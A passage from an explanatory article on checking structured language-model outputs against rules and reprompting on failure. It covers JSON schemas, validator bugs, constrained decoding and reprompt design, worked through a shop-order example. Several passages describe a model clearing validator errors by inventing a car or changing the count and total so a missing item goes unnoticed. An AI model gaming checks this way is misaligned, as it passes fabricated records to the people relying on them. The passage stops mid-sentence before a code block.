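# Rule-based checking and reprompting of structured language-model outputs: how it works and where it fails

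## Structured outputs, validators and repair loops: the basics

A structured output is a language model's reply in a fixed format that a program can read, such as a table, a function call, or a record in JSON, a plain-text notation that much software uses to exchange data. Models do not always follow the format, so many developers check each reply with ordinary code. If the reply breaks a rule, the code tells the model which one and asks again. This technique is called validated retry, reasking or self-correction, among other names.

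Programs need the fixed form because they cannot act reliably on prose. Tzolov (2026), in *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0*, calls natural language "a great interface for humans and a poor one for software". A program that stores a value or uses it to choose its next step must know where to find that value and what type to expect. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes two typical uses. In one, a program extracts tasks, due dates and owners from meeting notes. In the other, an assistant turns a customer's question about late orders into a database query that names a table, columns and conditions. Software often acts on such replies before anyone reads them.

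The written specification of the form is a schema: its fields, their types, the permitted values and the limits. LlamaIndex's *Reflection Workflow for Structured Outputs*, a tutorial for a Python library, starts from a sentence about someone who owns two cars, a Fiat Panda of 45 horsepower and a Honda Civic of 330. Here is a simplified schema for that task, with a minimum length added:

```json
{ "type": "array", "minItems": 2, "items": {
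    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "brand": {"type": "string"}, "model": {"type": "string"}, "power": {"type": "integer"} },
    "required": ["brand", "model", "power"]
} }
```

It requires a list of at least two items, each with a text brand, a text model and a whole-number power. For example, `{"brand": "Fiat", "model": "Panda", "power": 45}` is a valid item.

A model can break even a schema this small because it writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and by default it can pick any token in its vocabulary at every step. OpenAI gives the example of an opening curly brace, which is right at the start of a JSON object but ruins the record if it appears halfway through a field name. Training makes that mistake unlikely, but nothing in ordinary generation rules it out. The model also cannot go back, so if it writes a total before the list that the total describes,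 it commits to a number of items before producing them. Even a short introduction can cause a failure. Tzolov notes that Spring AI's strict parser fails on the letter H when a reply opens with "Here's the filmography" before the JSON.

Newer models still break schemas. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that the share of attempts that violated the schema ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

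### Validators and the errors they report

A validator is ordinary code that applies rules to a reply and returns either "pass" or a list of errors. Verma likens it to a contract in software engineering, a condition that one component's result must meet before the next component accepts it. A programmer can fix an ordinary software component that breaks its contract, but a program cannot fix a language model during a run and can only call it again. The error message, which would normally be logged for a person to read, becomes part of the model's next input, so its wording matters.

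A quantity error is a wrong number of items or a text outside its length limits. For example, a list might contain only the Fiat when more than one item is required.

A format error occurs when the output's syntax, fields, types or a single value breaks the schema. For example, the power "45Hp" is a format error because the schema requires a whole number. In Verma's study, identifiers had to begin with a lower-case letter, but for an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but starts with a digit.

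A logical conflict occurs when two or more values cannot all be true together, or when they break a rule of the subject matter. One of Verma's schemas has fields for a numeric confidence and the category it falls in. A confidence of 0.2 with the label "high" would be a conflict, although each value is acceptable alone.

### The repair loop

After a rejection the program sends the model a new request, the reprompt, which usually contains the rejected reply and the error. In LlamaIndex's tutorial the reprompt repeats the source passage and the schema, adds the earlier output and the validator's message, and ends with an instruction to return only valid JSON. The whole cycle is the repair loop:

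1. Generate: send the request to the model and collect the complete reply.
2. Check: run the validator on the reply.
3. If the validator returns no errors, pass the reply on to the rest of the program and stop.
4. If there are errors and the retry budget has run out, give up and report the failure.
5. Otherwise, build a reprompt from the original request, the rejected reply and the errors, and go back to step 1 with the reprompt as the request.

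The retry budget is the maximum number of further attempts the program allows. Without one, the program would run indefinitely, at growing cost, if the model never satisfied the validator. Some designs stop sooner. The loop in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, ends as soon as the same error message comes back twice.

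A repair loop also needs a clear way to report that it has run out of retries. LlamaIndex's example returns the text "Max retries reached" through the same channel as a successful result, so code that expects a list of cars must also check for that text.

Developers now have to write little code to get structured outputs in Spring AI, a Java framework whose version 2.0.0 Tzolov announced on 12 June in *Spring AI 2.0.0 GA Available Now* (2026). The developer defines a record type, and the framework turns it into a JSON schema, adds the schema to the prompt and parses the reply. By default, a reply that does not fit causes an exception and is not retried. The `validateSchema()` option turns on a repair loop. Spring AI then checks the reply against the schema and, if it fails, appends the error (for instance, "expected array, got string") to the prompt and repeats the call, with up to 3 attempts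 by default.

Even that number is less clear than it looks. Spring's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, the reference page for the feature, has both "up to 3 attempts" and "3 retry attempts" for the same default, and the two wordings differ by one call if the first request does not count as a retry. Other tools settle the matter in different ways:

- LlamaIndex's example sets `max_retries` to 3 and counts the first generation, which leaves a retry budget of two.
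- In Pydantic's *Retries*, the documentation of a Python framework for AI agents, a setting of 2 for the final answer means up to three requests.
- Verma's pipeline allows three further attempts, so four in all.

Anyone comparing success rates "after three tries" should check which three.

A blind retry repeats the original request without any information about the error. In LangChain, another framework, RetryWithErrorOutputParser sends the model the original prompt, the failed reply and the error, while RetryOutputParser leaves the error out. A blind retry can succeed because models usually choose among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce a different reply. Developers can remove that randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Handschuh and colleagues point out that the same input then produces the same reply, so repeating the request unchanged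 is useless.

Blind retries also differ from retries for a dropped connection or an overloaded server, where there is no reply to check. Pydantic distinguishes eight layers of an agent run where a "retry" can happen, and only three of them involve asking the model to correct anything. Retries at different layers multiply, so two corrections of the final answer, the usual two automatic repeats by the provider's client library and one repeat by the network layer can lead to 18 requests for a single answer.

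### Valid, correct, and improved by the loop

It is easy to confuse the claims that a repair loop's output is valid, that its output is correct, and that the loop caused the improvement, but each needs its own evidence.

An output is valid if it passes every rule in the validator. Running the validator shows whether it does, but how useful the result is depends on how well the rules are written.

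An output is correct if its values are true, or faithful to the source. Suppose the model swaps the two cars' figures and gives the Fiat 330 horsepower and the Honda 45. The record is wrong but still valid, because the list has two items, every field is present and both powers are whole numbers. OpenAI says that its own product's replies can match the schema and still contain mistaken values. Handschuh and colleagues sort failures into six kinds and treat "plausible but wrong" as the only kind that cannot be detected by checking the reply alone.

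A validator can also reject a correct output, which is a false alarm. If the owner in the example had only one car, the correct reply would be a list of one, and the validator would reject it for having fewer than two items. A model that receives the message "at least 2 items" can satisfy the rule by inventing a second car, in which case the loop would have replaced a true record with a false one.

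Measuring how much a repair loop's error messages help requires a comparison with blind retries, which resend the original prompt without the error message. If a validator rejects 20 of 100 replies and 15 of those pass after one reprompt, the number of valid records rises from 80 to 95. But if a blind retry would have fixed 14 of the 20, the error message accounts for only one of the 15 additional valid records.

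Tzolov argues for showing the model the error message because it then "knows what was wrong and can correct it". This is a reasonable expectation, but Tzolov gives no measurements to support it. However, *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that on one set of interactive search tasks, silent retries worked better than feedback because models shown their error often repeated the invalid move.

### From add-on library to built-in option

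The technique reached ordinary developers through open-source libraries in 2023. Shreya Rajpal, the creator of one of them, Guardrails AI, described its origin that May in the Latent Space podcast episode *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*. While building applications in late 2022, Rajpal found that the prompt was the only control a developer had, and that putting instructions in capitals and adding exclamation marks helped only so much. Guardrails wrapped the call to the model, checked the output and asked again if it failed. Developers could also choose how to handle failures in each field, so that breaking an important rule triggered a new request and breaking a less important one did not.

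Microsoft followed in July with TypeChat, which lets developers describe the output format they want as TypeScript types. Microsoft, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine (2023), said this was convenient because the TypeScript compiler can already check whether data fits a type, and its error messages can guide the repair. In September, Instructor's *Reasking When Validation Fails* (2023) described the same idea in a Python library, with a `max_retries` setting that covered both broken JSON and rule violations. The retries ran in a plain while loop, and the page included a request for contributors to build something more robust.

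Model providers then took over part of the job. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which uses constrained decoding to block any token that would break the required format as the model writes. Until then, according to OpenAI, developers had relied on open-source tools, prompting and "retrying requests repeatedly". According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, developers using the feature don't need to validate or retry badly formatted replies.

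The guide excludes two cases from that promise: replies in which the model refuses the request and replies that hit a length limit before they are complete. Providers also support different parts of the schema language. Verma adds that the cross-field checks developers write in Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so a provider cannot enforce them while the model writes.

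The repair loop survived as an optional setting. Spring AI 2.0 has separate switches for the loop and for the provider's own enforcement, and Tzolov recommends using both where a missing field or a wrong type would corrupt data downstream. By October 2026, Handschuh and colleagues had listed the loop as a standard design pattern called "Critique and Repair".

### Checking by code and checking by a model

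Some of these libraries use "validator" to include checks that go beyond coded rules. Instructor accepts language models as validators, and Rajpal's tool could test whether a summary was faithful to its source documents, which is hard to do with a rule.

A check written in code gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same reply, takes very little compute, and can identify the field and the rule that failed, but it can apply only rules that someone has written down. A model can judge meaning, though its verdict may change from one run to the next. If the same model wrote the reply, whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake, and studies of models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback have mostly been discouraging. This is why Verma rejects the label "self-correction" for a loop built on a validator, since the model rewrites the reply but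 the validator, which is outside the model, detects the error.

Handschuh and colleagues combine the two. The model must supply a quotation from the source with each value it extracts. Code then checks that the quotation occurs word for word in the source and that the value occurs in the quotation. The model's confidence never decides whether a value is accepted. For the two cars, this check would catch an invented figure of 200 horsepower but miss the swap. A record that gives the Fiat 330 horsepower and quotes the words about the Honda would pass, unless somebody adds a rule that the brand must also appear in the quotation.

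## How rules detect quantity errors, format errors and logical conflicts

Suppose a customer sends a shop this message: "Please send 2 lamps at €30, 1 chair at €60 and 4 cables at €5. The total is €140. We need delivery by 12 March 2026." A model turns it into a record for the shop's software:

```json
{ "items": [
    {"name": "lamp", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 30},
    {"name": "chair", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 60}
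  ],
  "item_count": 3,
  "total": 140,
  "delivery_date": "12 March" }
```

The shop uses `item_count` for the number of order lines and wants dates as year, month and day. The correct record therefore has three lines, a count of 3, a total of 140 and the date `2026-03-12`. The model left out the cables and shortened the date. Three rules in Python catch this:

```python
import re

def check(order):
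    errors = []
    listed = len(order["items"])
    if listed != order["item_count"]:
        errors.append(f"item_count is {order['item_count']}, but items has {listed} entries")
    if not re.fullmatch(r"\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}", order["delivery_date"]):
        errors.append(f"delivery_date is '{order['delivery_date']}', expected YYYY-MM-DD")
    subtotal = sum(i["quantity"] * i["unit_price"] for i in order["items"])
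    if subtotal != order["total"]:
        errors.append(f"order lines sum to {subtotal}, but total is {order['total']}")
    return errors
```

All three rules fire, and the validator returns a quantity error, a format error and a logical conflict:

```
item_count is 3, but items has 2 entries
delivery_date is '12 March', expected YYYY-MM-DD
order lines sum to 120, but total is 140
```

The model made only two mistakes, though. Leaving out the cables caused both the count error and the sum error, because both rules read the same list. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how failures of different rules correlate. Fifteen models wrote short texts under up to 12 rules at once, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and code checked each rule. Failures were almost independent, with an average correlation of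 0.07. But the correlation was 0.50 between a rule on the number of sentences and a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a word, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks both. The number of errors listed is therefore a poor measure of how much is wrong with a reply.

The rules also detect only that two values disagree, not which one is wrong. Changing `item_count` to 2 and `total` to 120 would clear two of the errors, but the order would still be missing the cables.

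### The usual rules for each type of error

The simplest quantity rule sets a minimum or maximum number of items, written in JSON Schema as `minItems` and `maxItems`. Another compares the length of a list with a number stated elsewhere in the reply, as the order check does. Rules can also limit the length of text. Verma's schemas capped a fact at 400 characters and a note on coverage at 250. Characters are easy to count, but word and sentence counts depend on how the code splits the text.

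If the program already has a list of the items the reply must cover, it can compare the reply with that list. Say the shop asks a model to sort 50 numbered emails. The reply should contain each number exactly once, and a rule can find any numbers that are missing, repeated or unknown. A count alone would miss some of these errors, because a reply that skips email 17 and repeats email 18 still has 50 entries. The order example has no such list, since the customer's message is the only record of what the customer wants.

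Format rules start with parsing, which turns the reply's text into data. The validator then checks that every required field is there, that each value has the right type, that text matches any required pattern, and that a field with a fixed set of permitted values holds one of them. Each of these rules can be stricter or looser than the developer assumes:

- Pydantic's default mode, which Verma used, converts compatible types and ignores extra fields. A total of `"140"` in quotation marks would pass as a number.
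- The date pattern above accepts `2026-13-45`. Only code that parses the text as a date would reject it.
- A pattern can contain a length limit. The one for Verma's identifiers allowed only 2 to 30 characters after the first letter, so a 40-character identifier produces a pattern error although its only fault is its length.

Logical rules compare values with each other or with facts about the subject. Besides sums, they commonly check the order of dates (delivery cannot come before the order) and references between records (an invoice for customer 881 requires that customer 881 exist). Verma's pipeline, for example, requires the entity the model marks as main to appear in the model's own list of entities. Domain rules come from people who know the business, such as a rule that the shop sells cables only in pairs or does not deliver on Sundays.

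Some rules apply only under a condition, such as "if the order is cancelled, give a reason". Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, check such rules by translating the whole instruction into a logical formula, with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and running it through Z3, a program that solves such formulas. A model checks requirements that depend on meaning, such as a positive tone.

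### Looking for values in the source

None of the rules so far looks at the customer's message. A grounding check does: it searches the source for a value or quotation from the record. The quotation check that Handschuh and colleagues use is one form. A cruder one compares the numbers on each side:

```python
def numbers(text):
    return set(re.findall(r"\d+", text))

numbers(message) - numbers(json.dumps(order))   # {'4', '5', '2026'}
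numbers(json.dumps(order)) - numbers(message)   # {'3'}
```

The first comparison finds numbers in the message that are missing from the record. It returns the quantity and price of the cables and the year of the delivery date, so unlike the three earlier rules, it identifies both of the model's mistakes. The second comparison finds numbers in the record that are missing from the message, so it would catch an invented price. Here it returns only the 3 in `item_count`, which the model was right to calculate.

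Grounding checks produce many false alarms like that harmless 3. They would also flag the correct date, `2026-03-12`, because the customer wrote "March" and the message contains no "03". A phone number in the message would look like a number the model had omitted. Searching for bare text instead of whole numbers can miss errors, because it would find a "3" inside "30". Grounding therefore works best on values that the model should copy unchanged. For a value that it must convert, the developer can also ask the model for the original words and convert them in code.

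### The order of checks

Validators usually parse the reply first, then check each field, compare fields, and finally consult the source or a database. Later stages depend on earlier ones, since code cannot look up `item_count` in text that it has failed to parse, or multiply a price by a quantity written as "two". It also makes sense to leave slow lookups until the fast checks have passed.

However, a validator that stops at the first failed stage returns only that stage's errors. Suppose the model had also wrapped the order in a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code in chat. A strict parser fails on the first backtick and reports invalid JSON. The model removes the fence, and the validator reports the date error. The model corrects the date, and the validator then reports the count and sum errors caused by the missing cables. If the system allows only two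 retries, the model never gets to correct those errors. In one set of runs, Verma found another violation in more than half of the fenced replies.

Developers can avoid much of this. Code can strip a fence without asking the model. A validator can also run every rule whose inputs are available, as `check` does when it adds up the lines despite the bad date. `check` would crash if `items` were missing, so a real version needs a guard. Verma advises recording both the formatting failure and any errors it hides. Otherwise, an engineer who changes the prompt to prevent fences may think the change caused length errors that were already there.

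### Blocking errors while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies some rules while the model generates its reply. The company .txt, which sells software for this, describes the procedure in a post on the JSON Schema website (JSON Schema, 2025). The software works out from the schema every path that a valid reply could take. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software removes the tokens that the schema rules out, and the model chooses from the rest.

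In the order example, the decoder would allow only the start of a whole number after `"item_count":`. If the schema requires a date in the standard form, which starts with a four-digit year, the model could not write "12 March" because the decoder would not allow a space after "12".

How hard a rule is to enforce this way depends on how much the decoder has to remember. The .txt post sorts schema features into three levels:

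- For types, permitted values and simple patterns, a machine with a fixed number of states is enough.
- Nested objects and lists need a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open.
- Some rules depend on earlier content. To guarantee that a list has no duplicates, the decoder has to remember every item so far, and conditional rules change with what the model has already written.

In December 2025, .txt was still working on that last group, specifically `uniqueItems`, `dependentRequired` and `if`/`else`, and wrote that nobody else supported them during generation. That is a vendor's account of its competitors, but Verma cites an independent 2025 comparison by Geng and colleagues, who ran six frameworks on about ten thousand real schemas and found that support for schema features varied substantially.

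Commercial services differ too. This table compares OpenAI's list of supported keywords with the one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes for its Bedrock service:

| Rule | OpenAI | AWS Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Types and permitted values | Yes | Yes |
| Text patterns and date formats | Yes | Yes, except some advanced pattern features |
| Smallest and largest number | Yes | No |
| Number of items in a list | Minimum and maximum | Minimum only, and only 0 or 1 |
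| Length of a text | Not on the list | No |
| `item_count` matches the list | No | No |
| Lines add up to the total | No | No |

OpenAI's guide is not quite clear on whether its models support limits on text length. It lists only `pattern` and `format` as string keywords, but it also lists `minLength` and `maxLength` among the features that fine-tuned models "additionally" lack, which suggests that other models might support them. Fine-tuned models also lack patterns, number limits and list lengths, so developers who fine-tune a model lose most of the quantity rules in the table.

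Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees valid JSON with the right types and required fields, but it doesn't enforce every limit a schema can set. When a schema contains an unsupported limit, such as a maximum text length, most of Anthropic's client libraries remove it from the schema and add it to the field's description, so the model receives it only as an instruction. Libraries that validate replies then check them against the original schema, which still includes the limit. The Java library instead rejects a schema with unsupported limits before sending it.

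Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for number limits, among other keywords. In a comparison last checked in February 2026, .txt reported that Gemini silently ignores keywords it does not support. This is arguably the worst outcome for a developer, who may believe a limit is in force when it isn't.

The split between decoding and validation is fairly stable, even though the lists of supported schema features change. Decoding can enforce most format rules. A validator still has to check text length, exact list lengths on some services, uniqueness, coverage of a known list, and cross-field rules like the order's count and sum. JSON Schema cannot express those cross-field rules, so even full support for it would not have caught the missing cables.

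Constrained decoding can also make a model invent values. OpenAI requires every field in the schema to be present and warns that a model may hallucinate to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it. If a customer gives no delivery date but the schema requires one, the model will make one up. OpenAI's remedy lets the field hold either a date or `null`.

OpenAI and Google both keep the schema's field order in the reply, so a developer can put `items` before `item_count` and `total` to make the model list the items before it gives a count. This makes the count and total more likely to match the items but doesn't guarantee it.

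### When the rule is wrong

Validators can have bugs. Suppose the programmer who wrote the order check had misread `item_count` as the number of units, so the count rule added up the quantities. The rule would wrongly pass the faulty record, which has no cables, because 2 + 1 = 3 matches `item_count`. It would also wrongly reject the correct record, because 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 does not match.

The sum rule rejects a correct order if the total includes a delivery charge. It also rejects a correct order for three stickers at €0.10, because Python's floating-point arithmetic computes 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. The usual fix for this rounding error is to count in cents or allow a small tolerance.

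Vasileva shows how common such faults can be even in carefully built checks. An audit of an earlier version of the benchmark, with 30 rule-checking programs, went through all 55,962 failures they had reported and found 5,733 discrepancies, or 10.2%. There were eight causes:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's comments on its own answer | 3,721 | An essay without the letter "j" ends with a note that it avoids the letter "j" |
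| Markdown symbols | 892 | A heading that should start with "H" starts with "#" |
| Code blocks in the text | 503 | The checker counts full stops inside code as ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | The checker takes "1." for a sentence |
| Puzzles with several solutions | 234 | The checker accepts only one of them |
| Numbers written as words | 126 | Another rule bans digits, so the model writes "one." and the checker cannot read the list |
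| Variant formats | 124 | Bullets use asterisks instead of dashes |
| Wording of relations | 92 | The model writes "is above" where the checker expects "above" |

The cases add up to 6,071, so some failures were probably counted under more than one cause. Vasileva concedes that the variant formats are arguably genuine failures, since the instructions specified the format.

Most of these faults lie in the code that reads the text, before any rule applies. Ten of the 30 checkers had no discrepancies. The fix for the two largest causes was to have models put their final answer between tags and to check only the text inside. That would have removed about 80% of the problem, but when a model quoted the instructions, tags included, the new code treated the quotation as the answer. This bug affected more than 7,500 scored results.

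Vasileva found this bug in a spot check of the later version, which has 36 rules. A model re-judged samples of replies that had narrowly failed, and people then confirmed or dismissed each disagreement. In the rules on sentence order, between 33% and 59% of these near misses were false alarms. A faulty parser for logic puzzles had caused 1,051 more false alarms, and repairing it would raise one model's pass rate on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed three of the four faults before the final analysis. The fourth, in the code that reads ordered lists, remains and accounted for about 27% of the sampled failures of the rule that depends on it.

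The 10.2% figure should not be used to predict the rate for JSON records, because several of its biggest causes come from finding sentences and answers in free text, and a JSON record marks where each value begins and ends. The smaller causes still apply. A rule that accepts only "lamp" will reject "lamps", and a rule written for only one correct solution will reject the others.

Rules can be too lenient as well. Vasileva also audited passing replies and found that 82.4% of those that passed a rule requiring code blocks contained empty blocks, with the markers but no code.

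Audits of more complex checkers have found similar defects. *Veritas* (2026) examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, and found 27 whose official checker accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. It counted a defect only when running an actual solution exposed it. One checker for a genetics task measured precision only over the genes that belonged in the answer, so wrong extra genes did not lower the score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model.

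A likely reason is that the validator's message looks authoritative and models do make mistakes. The same paper suggests examining the check first when several independently produced answers agree with each other but all fail it.

### Rules written by models

Writing rules takes time, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from a set of model outputs labelled right or wrong. A model drafts several small sets of Python functions that each return true or false for an output. Another call to the model examines the outputs that a set misjudged, looking for loopholes and overly strict rules, and a further call writes revised versions. The system repeats this for 20 rounds and keeps the best set, which never had more than six functions.

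The researchers sorted the functions into seven categories. Applied to the order, they might look like this:

- **Format and structure:** the record parses and has all four fields.
- **Surface text:** the date matches the pattern.
- **Presence of content:** every order line has a price.
- **Internal consistency:** `item_count` matches the list.
- **Stand-ins for correctness:** the price of a chair is within the usual range.
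- **Calculation:** the lines add up to the total.
- **Guards against cheating:** the record is not a copy of the example in the prompt.

Format checks were the most common category before and after the search. The search reduced the number of presence checks and added consistency checks and indirect checks of correctness, which suggests that the rules a model writes first tend to be shallow.

First drafts were also inaccurate. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka scored each set by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that the set accepts. With five models on four benchmarks, first drafts scored between 25.7 and 56.6, and refined sets between 37.8 and 96.4. These scores come from the same outputs that guided the search. On another model's answers to the same tasks, the best set for function calls scored 74.3, down from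 96.4, and the set that GPT-5.4 wrote for those tasks scored 49.7, down from 85.1.

The published code shows several ways such rules fail. A first draft of the rules for programming problems rejected any solution containing "for " three or more times if the problem had large inputs, on the assumption that it would be too slow, but three short loops in a row are fast. A first draft for mathematics problems accepted an answer if the same number also appeared earlier in the closing lines, so a wrong answer stated twice would pass. The refined set for mathematics rejects everything if a field called `reference_answer` is empty, so a program without an answer key can't use it.

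Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave the refined functions to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to check a draft before answering. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on a benchmark of detailed instructions, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls. The comparison did not include the model reviewing its draft without the functions, so some of the gain may come from the review itself. The system had also developed the functions on the same benchmarks.

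In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a harder and perhaps more typical case, in which the model must write a checker from the task alone, without labelled examples. They ran the checkers that 19 models wrote for 222 tasks on nearly 5,000 hidden test solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. They did much better on function calls, the task type closest to the records discussed here, accepting 79.2% of correct solutions on average.

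In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 87.9% of the false alarms came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for a bank's customer-service task, and its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker therefore rejected all nine correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra had tested the checker, but its test solution did not use that query, and it never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

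Models can also write a checker for each instruction as it arrives, as in the system of Su and colleagues. If the code crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, the system drops the code and asks a model to judge the output instead, even if code could have checked the requirement.

A validator needs its own tests, whoever writes the rules. Yin and colleagues screened the official checkers of their source benchmarks before using them, and excluded 45 of 267 tasks for confirmed defects. In 35 of those, the code that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes. One of their screening methods would suit the order check: confirming that the test cases would expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only a single model answer. For the order, the test cases would need to include at least the correct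 record, the faulty one, and a correct record with its lines in a different sequence.

The other is to break one rule on purpose and see whether any test result changes. If the programmer deletes the sum rule, the record without cables still fails because its count and date are wrong, so the test results don't show that the rule is missing. The tests should include a record that breaks only the sum rule, such as one with all three lines, the right count and date, and a chair at €50.

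## How each type of error is sent back for repair

The validator returned three errors for the order. For each one, the program can correct the error in code, ask the model for one field again, ask for the whole record again, or stop and hand the case over.

The repair method depends mainly on where the right value is. If the rejected reply already contains it, as when a code fence surrounds valid JSON, code can repair the reply without calling the model. If the value is in the customer's message, the model has to read the message again. Asking for one field is enough when only that field is wrong, but a missing order line affects the list, the count and the sum. If the customer never gave a delivery date, another attempt can only produce a guess.

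Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, part of the library's documentation, lets developers set the response for each rule:

- `REASK` returns the output to the model with the reason for the failure.
- `FIX` corrects the output in code.
- `FIX_REASK` tries code first and asks the model only if the corrected output still fails.
- `FILTER` drops the failing field and keeps the rest.
- `REFRAIN` returns nothing.
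- `EXCEPTION` raises an error that the surrounding program must handle.
- `NOOP` only logs the failure.

For complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends raising exceptions, because the program can then respond differently depending on which rules failed. `FILTER` would be a poor choice for the order. If the count and sum rules were attached to `item_count` and `total`, `FILTER` would drop both fields and leave a two-line record with no sign that the cables are missing.

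### Six kinds of failure

Handschuh and colleagues choose the response by the kind of failure. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to the order:

| Failure | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | Ask again with the problem stated, up to a limit | The date is "12 March" |
| Not grounded | Reject the statement and record the reason | A lamp costs €35, a price the customer never mentioned |
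| Not allowed | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn | The model books a Sunday delivery |
| Incomplete | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown | The cables are missing |
| Failed call | Stop and record the reason | The model did not reply in time |
| Plausible but wrong | None from the reply alone; needs grounding, a second reader or a person | The date is `2026-03-21` |

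Each type of error needs its own label because a program that mixes them up can record an approval when the check itself has failed. Handschuh and colleagues describe two hackathon systems that did this. One recorded "yes" when the model acting as judge was unreachable, and the other recorded "clean" when the reply was not JSON.

The last type of error is output that is wrong but passes the check. It is listed so that nobody assumes a passed check rules it out, and it can be the largest group. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested two small models that translated orders into JSON. With one model, 14.9% of the results parsed but were wrong, and only 0.3% failed to parse. With the other, the figures were 19.1% and 0.1%. Cross-field rules would probably catch some of these errors, but a wrong date that fits the pattern would still pass.

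A second reader is another model, or another run of the same one, that answers the same question. In the version Handschuh and colleagues describe, the rules accept answers that agree, accept a majority answer and record the count, and pass on disagreements as unclear.

### When to stop

Their published repair program stops when the same message comes back twice in a row or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of attempts. The maximum is 3 in the example, including the first draft, which leaves two retries.

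Comparing messages word for word can miss progress or make a repeated fault look new. If a note is limited to 400 characters and the model shortens it from 700 to 420, the message "at most 400 characters" comes back unchanged, and the program stops although one more attempt would probably succeed. The order check puts the current values into its messages, so if the model changes `item_count` from 3 to 4 without fixing the fault, the message still changes.

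The early stop also misses a model that alternates between two errors. If one attempt fixes the count but breaks the sum, and the next does the reverse, no two consecutive messages match, and only the fixed limit ends the loop. A program could catch more of these cases by recording which rules failed and by how much, and comparing each attempt with all earlier ones.

When the program stops, it should hand over every rejected reply with its errors, because an earlier reply may be closer to the truth than the last one. Handschuh and colleagues keep all replies on record. In their pattern for undecided cases, a person receives the case with a model's assessment, which is only advisory.

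### Reprompts for the order

Each request below would also include the customer's message and the rejected record.

The date needs a request for one field. Code could have converted "12 March 2026", but the model dropped the year, and only the customer's message contains it:

```
delivery_date is "12 March". It must be a full date in the form YYYY-MM-DD.
Find the delivery date in the customer's message and return only this field.
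If the message does not give a full date, return null.
```

The quantity error needs the list as well as the count:

```
item_count is 3, but items has 2 entries.
Read the customer's message again and list every product ordered, with its
quantity and unit price. Then count the order lines.
Return items and item_count.
```

The logical conflict could come from any of several values, so the model should return the whole record:

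```
The order lines sum to 120 (2 x 30 + 1 x 60), but total is 140.
A line may be missing, or a quantity, price or total may be wrong.
Compare each value with the customer's message and return the whole record.
```

Merging the last two requests is better, because the missing cables caused both errors. If the program sent them separately and combined the answers, it might add the cables twice.

Systems differ in how much information they put into a reprompt. *FlowMind* (2026), a paper on turning a model's reasoning into workflows, prints two templates. The template for replies that cannot be parsed instructs the model only to return a valid JSON object with no text around it. The template for failed function calls adds the function's name, the arguments the model used, the error, the correct signature and the number of retries so far. This difference makes sense because a model can usually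 fix a missing bracket without new information but cannot guess a parameter's correct name.

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), on extracting solar cell data from research papers, describes a loop that requests the whole record again up to three times, with the error history appended. The history is essential because the pipeline runs at temperature zero, so an unchanged prompt would probably produce the same errors.

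A reprompt can also limit what the model may change. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generate exam questions with one model and check them with another. If a question fails because of its format, the first model may change only the structure. If it fails because of its content, the model may rewrite the question, the options or the answer, but must keep the concept and the type of thinking required. Every repaired question then goes through all the checks again.

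### Two repairs that pass

Suppose the model has corrected the date. It can clear the remaining two errors by restoring the cables:

```json
{ "items": [
    {"name": "lamp", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 30},
    {"name": "chair", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 60},
    {"name": "cable", "quantity": 4, "unit_price": 5}
  ],
  "item_count": 3, "total": 140, "delivery_date": "2026-03-12" }
```

Or it can change two numbers:

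```json
{ "items": [
    {"name": "lamp", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 30},
    {"name": "chair", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 60}
  ],
  "item_count": 2, "total": 120, "delivery_date": "2026-03-12" }
```

The first draft had visible errors, but both records pass all three rules. The shop that receives the second one sends two lamps and a chair, charges €120, and learns about the cables when the customer complains.

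Because the validator's messages do not indicate which side of a mismatch is wrong, the reprompt should tell the model which value to trust:

```
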